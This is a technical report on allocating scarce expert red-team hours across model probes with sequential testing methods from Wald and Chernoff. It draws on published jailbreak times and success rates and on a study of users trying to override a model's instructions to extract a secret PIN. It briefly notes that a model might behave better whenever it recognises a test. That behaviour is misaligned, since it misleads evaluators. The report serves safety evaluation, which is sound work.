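# Allocating scarce expert red-team hours across model probes by cost-aware sequential testing

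## Background: red-team hours, probes and sequential tests

AI red-teaming means testing an AI system by trying to make it fail. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers might try to get private company data out of an email assistant, or harmful instructions out of a chatbot. Much of this work needs people with rare skills, who have limited hours before a model's release. Statisticians have worked on a related problem since the 1940s. Their field, sequential analysis, studies how to gather evidence one observation at a time, when to stop, and what to observe next.

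### Who does red-teaming, and why hours run short

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, compares red-teaming to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. The bank finds a weakness if they get in and gains some evidence that its security works if they don't, though the strength of that evidence depends on what they tried. A team that only picks locks will not find out whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. So the designers of an exercise first write a threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses, and the people and situations that might expose them.

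The term "red teaming" covers work by several kinds of tester. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, applies it to third-party evaluation, but developers also have their own teams, such as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with independent evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance as a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Nusca (2026), in *Gray Swan revamps red-teaming contest for AI agents*, reported on a contest, open to the public, to fool AI agents, with $300,000 at stake.

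More testers do not necessarily mean more expert hours, because someone has to know enough to tell a dangerous output from one that only looks dangerous. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from Scale AI, recommends testing a model as a coding agent and then having cyber experts judge whatever the agent built. Software helps testers run more tests, but it helps less with judging the results. In CSET's survey of 23 red-teaming resources, more than half of the tools that run tests used an AI model to score the answers, and the documentation gave no assurance that those scores were reliable.

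Calendar time also limits testing. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90, before a developer may use a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The wait might need to grow, annawang argues, because more capable models have problems that are harder to bring out quickly, such as those that appear over long tasks or among many agents working together. OpenAI plans to let outside groups assess models during training as well as before launch, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that it named no partner and set no access terms. Earlier access would spread the work over more weeks, but it would also give the same experts more versions of the model to test.

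Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI evaluation, compares two ways to spend 50 red-team hours. In the first, 50 red-teamers spend one hour each and cover a wide range of attack categories. In the second, five experts each spend ten hours on a single category and develop long, sophisticated attacks. The chapter concludes that neither plan is better in every respect. The broad plan covers more of the ways a model could fail, but the deep plan produces harder tests. Only hard tests can separate a very robust model from a fairly robust one, since both will resist the easy attacks.

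Both plans also decide everything in advance. A team could instead start with broad testing, review the results, and move its remaining hours to where they would be most informative. The chapter includes one such option, an adaptive evaluation that chooses each test based on the model's earlier responses. Sequential analysis is relevant to this kind of evaluation.

The statistical methods apply only to tests with recorded outcomes, which limits their scope. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed in generative AI to finding flaws in individual models, with too little attention to how models, users and environments interact. The criticism has merit, but looking for model-level flaws is the part of red-teaming that produces countable results.

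### Measuring the evidence from one session

A *probe* is a test run on a model that returns an outcome, such as whether the model gave a harmful answer. Probes with the same procedure, cost and outcome rates form a *probe type*, and a *session* is one use of a probe type by an expert. A *hypothesis* is a possible state of the model that the testers want to tell apart from others. The *elicitation rate* is the probability, under a given hypothesis, that a session elicits the behaviour being tested for. A *clean result* is a session, or a series of sessions, that does not elicit the behaviour.

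The elicitation rate is measured per session, not per attempt, and the two rates can differ enormously. Stanford AIMS Lab calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Testers need to define a session before they compare any rates.

Suppose a model is either *vulnerable*, with an elicitation rate of 50% per session, or *resistant*, with a rate of 10%. A single success does not prove that the model is vulnerable, because sessions with a resistant model also succeed 10% of the time. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an outcome favors one hypothesis over the other. It is the outcome's probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Its logarithm is the *log-likelihood ratio*, which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

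| Outcome of one session | Probability if vulnerable | Probability if resistant | Likelihood ratio | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.00 | +1.61 |
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 | −0.59 |

A success moves the evidence 1.61 nats towards "vulnerable", and a clean session moves it 0.59 nats the other way. A tester can calculate the expected movement before running a session. If the model is vulnerable, successes and clean sessions are equally likely, so the expected movement is 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 nats towards the truth. If the model is resistant, it is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61 = 0.37 nats, also towards the truth.

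This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x) under the true hypothesis and q(x) under its rival, the formula is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)].

Here this number measures the *evidence per session*. It is not symmetric, as the two figures show, because the same probe type gathers evidence against a vulnerable model faster than it clears a resistant one. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, explains that the number matters because it measures how fast the probability of the false hypothesis shrinks towards zero as observations come in.

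To combine sessions, a tester adds up their log-likelihood ratios. The simple sum assumes *conditional independence*, which means that for someone who knows the true hypothesis, learning one outcome does not change the probability of another. For someone who does not know it, the probability can change. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the chance of success in the first session is 30%, and after one success the chance for the second rises to 43%, because the first success made "vulnerable" more believable. Conditional independence allows this connection between sessions but no other. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, an online lecture on Wald's work, makes the same distinction between knowing and not knowing the true hypothesis.

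Chernoff observed that most work on the sequential choice of experiments assumes that an experiment can be repeated with an independent outcome. This assumption can fail in ordinary situations. He gave the contrasting example of a doctor reading a heart patient's cardiogram, where taking the same measurement twice from the same cardiogram only corrects for measurement error.

### Wald's test

Sequential analysis grew out of a wartime complaint about wasted test firings. According to QuantEcon, which draws on Milton Friedman's memoirs, the standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fix a number of firings, say 1,000, and count the results at the end. Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy objected that an experienced ordnance officer would often see long before the end that one design was better. Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then statisticians at Columbia University, could not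 fully solve the problem and took it to their colleague Abraham Wald. Wald published his solution, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

The procedure is short. The tester picks an *error limit* δ, the largest acceptable probability of a wrong decision, and starts a running total at zero. After each session the tester adds the log-likelihood ratio of its outcome. If the total reaches ln(1/δ), the tester stops and declares the model vulnerable. If it falls to −ln(1/δ), the tester stops and declares it resistant. Anywhere in between, there is another session. (Wald's own recommended threshold, for equal error limits, is ln[(1−δ)/δ], which is nearly the same when δ is small.)

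With δ at 5%, the thresholds in the example are +3.00 and −3.00. If the sessions come out clean, clean, success, clean, success, success, the running total is −0.59, −1.18, +0.43, −0.15, +1.46, +3.06, and testing ends after the sixth session with the verdict "vulnerable". Two successes at the start would have led to the same verdict, and six clean sessions at the start would have led to the opposite one.

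A threshold of ln(1/δ) keeps errors below δ because any series of outcomes that ends at the upper threshold is at least 20 times as probable under "vulnerable" as under "resistant" (e³·⁰⁰ is about 20). The total probability of all such series cannot exceed 1 under "vulnerable", so it cannot exceed 1/20 under "resistant". The chance of wrongly calling a resistant model vulnerable is therefore at most 1/20, and the same argument with the roles reversed covers the other error. Coad (2020) gives the full derivation in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*.

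Wald also proved that the expected final total equals the evidence per session times the expected number of sessions. Dividing the threshold by the evidence per session therefore gives a quick estimate of the test's expected length: 5.9 sessions for a vulnerable model and 8.1 for a resistant one. The exact averages in this example are a little higher, about 6.5 and 8.6, mostly because the last session usually carries the total past the threshold. A team that fixed the number of sessions beforehand would need 13 to keep both error rates under 5%.

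Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that Wald's sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error probabilities no larger, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the average saving over a fixed-size test when evidence arrives continuously, an idealisation that approximates tests made of many small observations. When the two error limits are equal, the saving is 51% at a 5% limit and 58% at a 1% limit, and it always lies between 36% and 75%.

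The saving is guaranteed only when the two error limits are equal. Doerks and colleagues show that when the limits differ, the saving can be arbitrarily close to zero under whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. A safety team may well want unequal limits, because missing a dangerous flaw is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

The other qualification is that a single run can take longer than the average. In the example, about 8% of runs go past the 13 sessions of the fixed plan, whichever hypothesis is true, which is awkward for anyone with a release date. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) cites advice from a US military handbook to schedule for the longest test planners would allow rather than the expected one. It also notes that sequential methods are hard to use when scoring a result takes longer than the gap before the next test. A red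 team that waits days for an expert's verdict on one session has this problem.

### Chernoff's addition

Wald's tester decides only whether to continue, because every session is of the same type. A red team has many types of probe, some quick and shallow and others slow and thorough, so it also has to decide which to run next. Wojton and colleagues call it sequential *testing* when only the number of observations depends on earlier results, and sequential *design* when their composition does too.

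In *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959, reprinted 1992), the American statistician Herman Chernoff studied how to choose each experiment using the results so far. The paper opens with a scientist whose first experiments are tentative and who then uses a growing impression of the truth to design more informative ones. Cohen and Zhao (2014), in *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection*, write that Chernoff added an element of control to Wald's sequential testing, because the experimenter chooses among experiments whose observations follow different distributions, and chooses better as the true hypothesis becomes more certain. Later writers call the problem active hypothesis testing, and *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) treats it as a generalisation of Wald's problem.

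Chernoff's answer was a rule that picks experiments by their Kullback-Leibler divergences, given the hypothesis that currently looks true. He proved it optimal in the limit where the cost of an observation becomes very small relative to the loss from a wrong decision and the probability of error goes to zero. Expert hours are expensive, and a red team that used the rule to choose probes would be far from this limit if it could afford only twenty sessions. In 1973, Chernoff himself called the approach "very coarse" for problems of moderate size. Experts also get better or worse at a task, reuse each other's ideas, and have other models to test. These differences leave open whether the best rule for choosing experiments is also a good rule for allocating red-team hours.

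## Describing the decision, the probe types and their costs

To choose a probe with Chernoff's rule, a red team needs the hypotheses, the probe types, an elicitation rate for each pairing of hypothesis and probe type, the hours each session takes, and an error limit. Red teams usually start with none of these, only a request such as "find out whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model", and the theory offers little guidance on turning that request into numbers. The calculations also produce an answer whether or not the numbers are accurate.

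### From a brief to a list of inputs

Suppose the model answers questions in a chat window and also does *agentic tasks*, in which it takes a series of actions with software tools. The team can start by listing what the company would do differently depending on the result. It might release the model as planned, delay it to strengthen the conversation filters, or release the chat window and hold back the agent features. These options correspond to three hypotheses: the safeguards are sound, they are weak in conversation, or they are weak in agentic tasks. If two states of the model would lead to the same decision, the team has no reason to spend hours telling them apart.

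Conversation and agentic tasks deserve separate hypotheses because a model can resist attacks better in one than in the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, red-teamers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a few hours to find a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, that worked on single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious agentic task, but not reliably through a whole one. The gap seems to have been smaller for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI supplied, including in agentic settings.

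Each hypothesis then needs a definition that outcomes can support or contradict. It is more useful to define "sound" by the effort needed to break the safeguards, since it can't mean unbreakable. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which implies that a one-day session should usually end without a successful attack.

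The expert hours counted for a session should include preparation and judging the results, as well as the attack itself. The time needed for judging is easy to underestimate. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 responses. The grader flagged 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

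The company also has to set an error limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives a threshold from the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start at O, the company should release once the evidence has moved those odds towards safety by a factor of L × O. With L at 100 and even starting odds, the factor is 100, or 4.61 nats, which corresponds to a 1% error limit in Wald's test. If the starting odds are one to ten that the model is unsafe, the factor is 10. Wald's threshold doesn't depend on the starting odds, so a team that uses it doesn't have to agree on them.

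### What a clean session is worth

It is tempting to rank probe types by how often they break models. Kaur shows why this is a mistake. Suppose a probe type has an elicitation rate of q1 if the model has the weakness in question and q0 if it doesn't. A clean session then has a probability of 1 − q1 in the first case and 1 − q0 in the second, so n independent clean sessions move the evidence towards safety by

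n · |ln[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|.

Kaur compares two hypothetical red-team campaigns that both succeed against 90% of unsafe models. The first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, and a single clean run provides 2.20 nats of evidence that the model is acceptable. The second succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, and five clean runs together provide only 2.03 nats. If the second campaign succeeded against 90% of acceptable models, a clean run would provide no evidence, because the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model. An attack success rate measured only on unsafe models gives q1, which is not enough to determine how much evidence a clean run provides.

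The comparison makes the second campaign look better than it is, because it assumes that the runs come back clean. Against an acceptable model, five clean runs in a row would happen about once in 13,000 tries. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages over both outcomes, is 1.76 nats per run against an acceptable model for the first campaign and 0.012 for the second.

A benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with scored answers, is a probe type with very low rates of harmful answers. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. A clean run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives 0.26 nats of evidence that the model is acceptable. Matching one clean run of the better campaign would take about 4,400 clean prompts.

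Kaur uses the term *evidential ceiling* for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a clean benchmark, the ceiling depends on the largest number of prompts N that a team can afford. Let r be the acceptable harm rate divided by the unsafe one. To shift the odds by a factor F, the unsafe harm rate must be at least roughly

ln F / [N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 prompts and r at one half, this minimum is about one in 72,000 for a twofold shift, one in 22,000 for a tenfold shift and one in 11,000 for a hundredfold shift. No benchmark of that size can certify safety against rarer harms to the same standard, however varied its prompts. Setting the acceptable harm rate to zero would only halve these minimums, so they don't depend much on the choice of r.

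Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm has a rate below the threshold, since nobody has measured those rates well. The same formula gives encouraging results for common harms. At a harm rate of 1%, 458 prompts without a harmful answer are enough for a tenfold shift. Even one harmful answer in 520 prompts would be evidence of safety at that rate, because we would expect an unsafe model to produce about five.

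The formula supports spending expert hours on rare harms. A skilled tester who looks for the harmful behaviour can raise q1 far above the rate at which a fixed set of prompts elicits it. The gain disappears if the tester elicits the behaviour from acceptable models as often as from unacceptable ones.

The formula also requires independent trials, so an adaptive campaign, in which an expert bases each prompt on the last reply, counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favour is to count each prompt as a trial.

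### Published costs and success rates

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the clearest figures on expert time. Its red team took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, a roughly fortyfold difference. The team broke the first model through a publicly known weakness but needed a new attack for the second. The institute also reported 30 minutes for one provider's recent model and five hours for another's, and, within a single model, 10 minutes for non-biological requests and five hours for biological ones. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the red team, calls time-to-attack a "pretty rough metric". More recently, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from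 OpenAI's newest chatbot.

These figures are all times until success, but the theory uses the chance of success in a session of fixed length. A crude conversion is to assume that the attack is equally likely to succeed at any moment. If it takes T hours on average, a session of h hours then succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−h/T). A half-hour session would succeed 95% of the time against a model that takes ten minutes to break on average, and 7% of the time against one that takes seven hours, so the two are easy to tell apart. Telling a seven-hour model from a seventy-hour one takes longer sessions, because the success rates would be 7% and 1% in half an hour, compared with 68% and 11% in eight hours. These numbers only give a sense of scale, since the AISI figures describe individual models and experts don't search at random.

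Developers' system cards sometimes include the hours that testers spent without success. Anthropic reported that the firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying and failing to get ransomware from a model with safeguards much like Fable 5's. A public bounty on a similar model drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreaks and two that worked on a single task each, or about one success per 500 hours. That rate is weak evidence of what a specialist would achieve, because the participants could not automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. AISI likewise warned that its hours on Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks during a short testing window.

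FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, measured cost in dollars instead. For its leaderboard, Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreak variants at random from known components, and an experienced red-teamer specified another 500 by hand. A variant counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one of five domains. The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

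| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking models than for estimating what an expert's day costs. The counts are more useful here. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model is as weak as Gemini 3.1 Pro or has an attack success rate close to zero, like the two strongest models. One clean expert variant provides 0.62 nats of evidence, and one clean random variant provides 0.018, about a thirty-fourth as much. But the tester can't add up the evidence from 500 expert variants as if they were independent, because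 one person chose them all and favoured the same few components.

FAR.AI also saved money by testing in stages. It first tried each variant on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than four. It then tested the remaining variants on 24 new requests, and only those that passed again went on to the full set of 72. If results are independent across requests, a variant that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first screen, so that screen discards few effective variants.

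The most detailed figures on human attempts come from *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026). They trained a model to keep following higher-priority instructions when a user tries to override them, for example by asking for a secret PIN. They had 127 remote workers attack the original model, the trained model, and the trained model with a monitor that checked its answers. Each combination of system and task type had a bounty of $30 per worker attacking it, usually $510 in total, which the successful workers shared.

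| System | Tasks | Attempts per task | Success per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

With these figures, the evidence from a clean result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. If the original model is the weak one, the trained model is the acceptable one, and a trial is one worker's whole effort on a task, a clean trial provides ln(0.883/0.638) = 0.32 nats of evidence. If every attempt counts as a trial, a clean effort of 52 attempts appears to provide 0.58 nats, nearly twice as much, although the worker has done the same work.

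The two success columns also don't quite match. For the original model, dividing success per task by attempts per task gives 1.1%, not the listed 1.5%. The last column may be an average over tasks, which gives quick successes more weight. A team using the figure would need to know how it was averaged.

### The running example

The example in the rest of the report uses the three hypotheses from the brief. Under H0 the safeguards are sound, under H1 they are weak in conversation, and under H2 they are weak in agentic tasks. The red team has three probe types. Type A is a scripted run whose results an expert reviews, type B is a short agentic session, and type C is a full-day campaign in which an expert may try anything. The rates in the example are invented.

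| Probe type | Hours per session | Elicitation rate under H0 | Under H1 | Under H2 | Clean session, H0 against H1 | Clean session, H0 against H2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reviewed scripted run | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 nats | 0 |
| B: short agentic session | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.81 nats |
| C: full-day campaign | 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.50 nats | 1.50 nats |

Type A can't detect agentic weaknesses, and type B can't detect conversational ones. Type C detects both but doesn't distinguish between them, so after a success the team still has to find out which safeguards to fix. By the crude conversion above, type C's rates imply that an expert needs five hours on average to break the model under H1 or H2, and about 76 hours under H0. The five-hour figure sets a demanding standard, since it was AISI's figure for some of the better-defended models of 2025.

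The half hour for type A includes the expert's review. If the team instead relied on an automated grader with the error rates that Timm and colleagues found, the recorded rates would change from 5% and 30% to about 6% and 25%. A clean session would then be worth 0.22 nats instead of 0.31, so the team would need 14 clean sessions instead of 10, though each would take much less expert time.

Those 10 sessions follow from the 5% error limit used earlier, which requires 3.00 nats. Ten clean sessions of type A take 5 hours and are enough to reject H1. Four clean sessions of type B take 8 hours and are enough to reject H2. Two clean sessions of type C reject both but take 16 hours, 3 more than types A and B combined. Even if the safeguards are sound, however, all 14 type A and B sessions come back clean only 39% of the time, compared with 81% for the two type C sessions. Any session that isn't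 clean means more testing, so the length of a clean run is not a good enough basis for choosing between the plans.

The example does not cover the case where the model is weak in both conversation and agentic tasks. A real team would probably want a fourth hypothesis for this case, with its own rates and decision.

### Estimating the rates from past models

To measure q1, testers need a model known to have the weakness. Kaur calls this a positive control and writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. OpenAI has given AISI versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, and has switched off selected safeguards during testing. A team could imitate H1 by switching off the filter on conversations, then run type A on the result several times. But a missing filter is easier to get past than a subtly flawed one, so the measured q1 would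 be too high, and clean sessions on the new model would seem more reassuring than they are. The same would happen if the new model behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

The reference model must also be able to do the harmful task, or its failures will look like good safeguards. Anthropic therefore chose cyber tasks that models at the level of its older Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. Its automated red-teamer elicited 73% of the tasks from Opus 4.7, 57% from Opus 4.8 and 5% from Fable 5. If Fable 5 represents sound safeguards, a clean task (one the red-teamer fails to elicit) provides 1.26 nats of evidence with Opus 4.7 as the weak reference, but only 0.79 with Opus 4.8. Both references are reasonable, but the evidence looks 60% stronger with Opus 4.7.

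Rates can go out of date within one release. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that the share of requests the model did not refuse fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on each new model. These reruns are a convenient source of rates, but developers try to fix the jailbreaks they know about, so a low rate may reflect those fixes more than general robustness.

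The changes also don't all go in one direction. Timm and colleagues found that the expert variants included 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better than the old one in the other four domains. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between models' capability and their resistance to attack, so a general rise in capability doesn't establish that a newer model resists attack better.

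Even with perfect reference models, small samples would leave the success rates very uncertain. Suppose a team ran type B 20 times on a weak model and 20 times on a sound one, and got 12 and 2 successes respectively, matching the rates in the table. The 95% confidence intervals would run from 36% to 81% for q1 and from 1% to 32% for q0. At the pessimistic ends of these intervals, 36% and 32%, a clean session would provide 0.07 nats of evidence instead of 0.81. The team could protect its error limit by using those pessimistic rates, but it would then need 46 clean sessions to reject H2 instead of the four the table implies.

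The 40 calibration sessions would take 80 hours, and calibrating type C the same way would take 320. Both are far more than the 13 or 16 hours of the clean runs that the sessions would be used to interpret. A red team could spread the calibration hours over several releases, but only if its probe types and the models' safeguards stayed similar enough for the old rates to apply. It could also start with rough rates and refine them during testing.

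## Choosing the next probe when sessions cost different amounts

Unlike the length of a clean run, Chernoff's procedure accounts for successful attacks and can be used to choose the next probe after one. Chernoff designed it for experiments that all cost the same, and later work extends it to sessions of different lengths.

### Chernoff's procedure

Before testing starts, the team works out one plan for each hypothesis. A plan is a mix of probe types that would confirm the hypothesis as fast as possible if it were true. Testing then repeats four steps:

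1. Find the leading hypothesis, which is the one that makes the outcomes so far most probable.
2. Draw the next probe type at random from the leader's plan.
3. Run the session and add the log-likelihood ratios of its outcome to the running totals. There is one total for each pair of hypotheses.
4. Stop if the leader is at least ln(1/δ) ahead of every rival, and declare it true. Otherwise return to step 1.

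To write the plans as a formula, let D_a(i, j) be the evidence per session that probe type a gives against hypothesis j when hypothesis i is true, and let s_a be the share of sessions that go to type a. The plan for hypothesis i is the set of shares that achieves

max over s of { min over j ≠ i of Σ_a s_a D_a(i, j) }.

The inner minimum picks out the rival that is hardest to rule out. The team can't stop until it has ruled out that rival too, so more evidence against the others doesn't help once they are further behind. In the running example, the evidence per session is as follows.

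| True hypothesis | Rival | Type A (0.5 h) | Type B (2 h) | Type C (8 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0: sound | H1 | 0.2005 | 0 | 1.1457 |
| H0: sound | H2 | 0 | 0.5507 | 1.1457 |
| H1: weak in conversation | H0 | 0.3238 | 0 | 1.3627 |
| H1: weak in conversation | H2 | 0.3238 | 0.5507 | 0 |
| H2: weak in agentic tasks | H0 | 0 | 0.7507 | 1.3627 |
| H2: weak in agentic tasks | H1 | 0.2005 | 0.7507 | 0 |

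Because of the zeros, a plan may have to mix session types. If H0 is true, a team that runs only type A or only type B could continue forever without clearing the model, so it needs both, or type C. If H1 is leading, type C alone is not enough. If costs are ignored, the best plan for H1 is 29% type C and 71% type B, which gives 0.39 nats per session against each rival.

The table also shows why the expected cost grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). The leader has to get ln(1/δ) ahead of its closest rival, and under a fixed plan its lead grows by the same amount per session on average. Cutting the error limit to a tenth adds 2.30 nats to the required lead, whether the limit was 5% or 0.005%, so it adds about the same number of sessions each time.

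*Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2013) shows that, with more than two hypotheses, a lead of ln T limits the probability of each particular wrong verdict to 1/T. At 3.00 nats, the chance of clearing a model that is weak in either conversation or agentic tasks is at most 5%. A sound model can be wrongly judged as H1 or H2, so its total chance of a wrong verdict could be as high as 10%. A threshold of ln 40, or 3.69 nats, would reduce that limit to 5%.

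Nitinawarat and Veeravalli also allow a different threshold for each verdict. A team that worries most about missing a flaw could require 4.61 nats before declaring a model sound, which limits the chance of that mistake to 1%, and only 3.00 before declaring one weak. The hours below are based on 3.00 nats throughout.

### Counting hours instead of sessions

Chernoff's original plans treat a half-hour scripted run and a full-day campaign as equally expensive. In his 1973 review, Chernoff dealt with unequal costs in one sentence, which says to use information per unit cost in place of information. Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025), in *Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Non-Homogeneous Costs*, worked out what this should mean. If c_a is the length of a session of type a in hours, the plan for hypothesis i should achieve

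R_i = max over s of { min over j ≠ i of Σ_a s_a D_a(i, j) } / { Σ_a s_a c_a }.

R_i is the expected evidence from one session against the hardest rival, divided by the expected length of that session. The expected number of hours is then about ln(1/δ)/R_i. Vershinin and colleagues measure evidence in bits, but the base of the logarithm cancels when calculating the hours.

They wrote that they were surprised to find no similar model in the literature on sequential testing, and *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits them with the ratio. But Nitinawarat and Veeravalli had already proved in 2013 that the same ratio was optimal, in a more general setting where an outcome may also depend on the one just before it. They also pointed out that costs affect only the choice of experiment. The stopping rule stays the same because it depends on how much evidence the team has.

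A team can find the best plan with linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Let x_a be the number of sessions of type a per hour of testing. The program is

maximise v, subject to Σ_a x_a D_a(i, j) ≥ v for every rival j, Σ_a c_a x_a = 1, and x_a ≥ 0.

The optimal value of v is R_i. Each product c_a x_a is the share of hours that goes to type a. Dividing each x_a by the sum of all the x_a gives the share of sessions that goes to type a.

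Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, states the same problem in a form that is easier to solve by hand: find the set of sessions that gives at least one nat of evidence against every rival in the fewest hours. If H0 is true, one nat against H1 takes 0.5/0.2005 = 2.49 hours of type A, and one nat against H2 takes 2/0.5507 = 3.63 hours of type B, for a total of 6.13 hours. Type C takes 8/1.1457 = 6.98 hours to give one nat against both, so types A and B can supply any evidence it provides in less time.

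The best plan for H0 is therefore to spend 41% of the hours on type A and 59% on type B. This plan takes about 18.4 hours to reach 3.00 nats, compared with 20.9 if the team always chooses type C. The next table gives the plan for each of the three hypotheses and the hours it would take if that hypothesis were true.

| True hypothesis | Cost-aware plan, by hours | Hours | Plan that ignores cost, by sessions | Hours |
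|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | 41% A, 59% B | 18.4 | all C | 20.9 |
| H1 | all A | 4.6 | 29% C, 71% B | 28.5 |
| H2 | all B | 8.0 | all B | 8.0 |

The saving is 12% if the model's safeguards are sound, 84% if they are weak in conversation, and 0% if they are weak in agentic tasks. The cost-aware plans never use the full-day campaign, although it provides the most evidence per session against H0's rivals.

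Nitinawarat and Veeravalli give a similar example with three hypotheses. One experiment separates the leading hypothesis from both rivals, and two others separate it from one rival each. The first is the best choice as long as it costs less than the other two together. Their experiments are equally informative, so they can compare costs directly, whereas a red team has to compare hours per nat. By that measure, type C would become the best choice for H0 if a campaign took less than 7.0 hours.

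The margin is only an hour, and estimates of session length can easily be off by that much. Near the break-even point, though, both choices take almost the same time, so a wrong choice adds little. Campaigns may also end early when they succeed, so their average length depends on the model. If an attack is equally likely to succeed at any moment, a type C session that stops at the first success lasts 7.6 hours on average against a sound model and 4.0 against a weak one. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2014) allows for costs that depend on the true hypothesis, and the ratio keeps the same form. At 7.6 hours, type C would still be a worse choice than the mix if H0 were true.

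A short example shows how the team moves between plans. Suppose the first three sessions, of types A, B and A, all come back clean. H0 is now 0.61 nats ahead of H1 and 0.81 ahead of H2. The next type A session succeeds, which moves the total 1.79 nats towards H1 and puts H1 1.18 nats ahead of H0. The team switches to H1's plan and runs only type A. If H0 is true, most of these sessions will come back clean, and after four clean ones H0 leads again by 0.04 nats. The two hours spent on those four sessions are still useful, because the team needed evidence against H1 anyway.

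### Shares of hours and shares of sessions

Vershinin and colleagues say it is wrong to divide each probe type's evidence by its cost and then proceed as before, an approach they call the "bit-per-buck" heuristic. In their simulations, it incurred about ten times the cost of their own rule. Yet Chernoff's sentence about information per unit cost sounds like a recommendation of this approach, and the hand calculation above relied on evidence per hour, which is the quantity a team with limited hours should care about.

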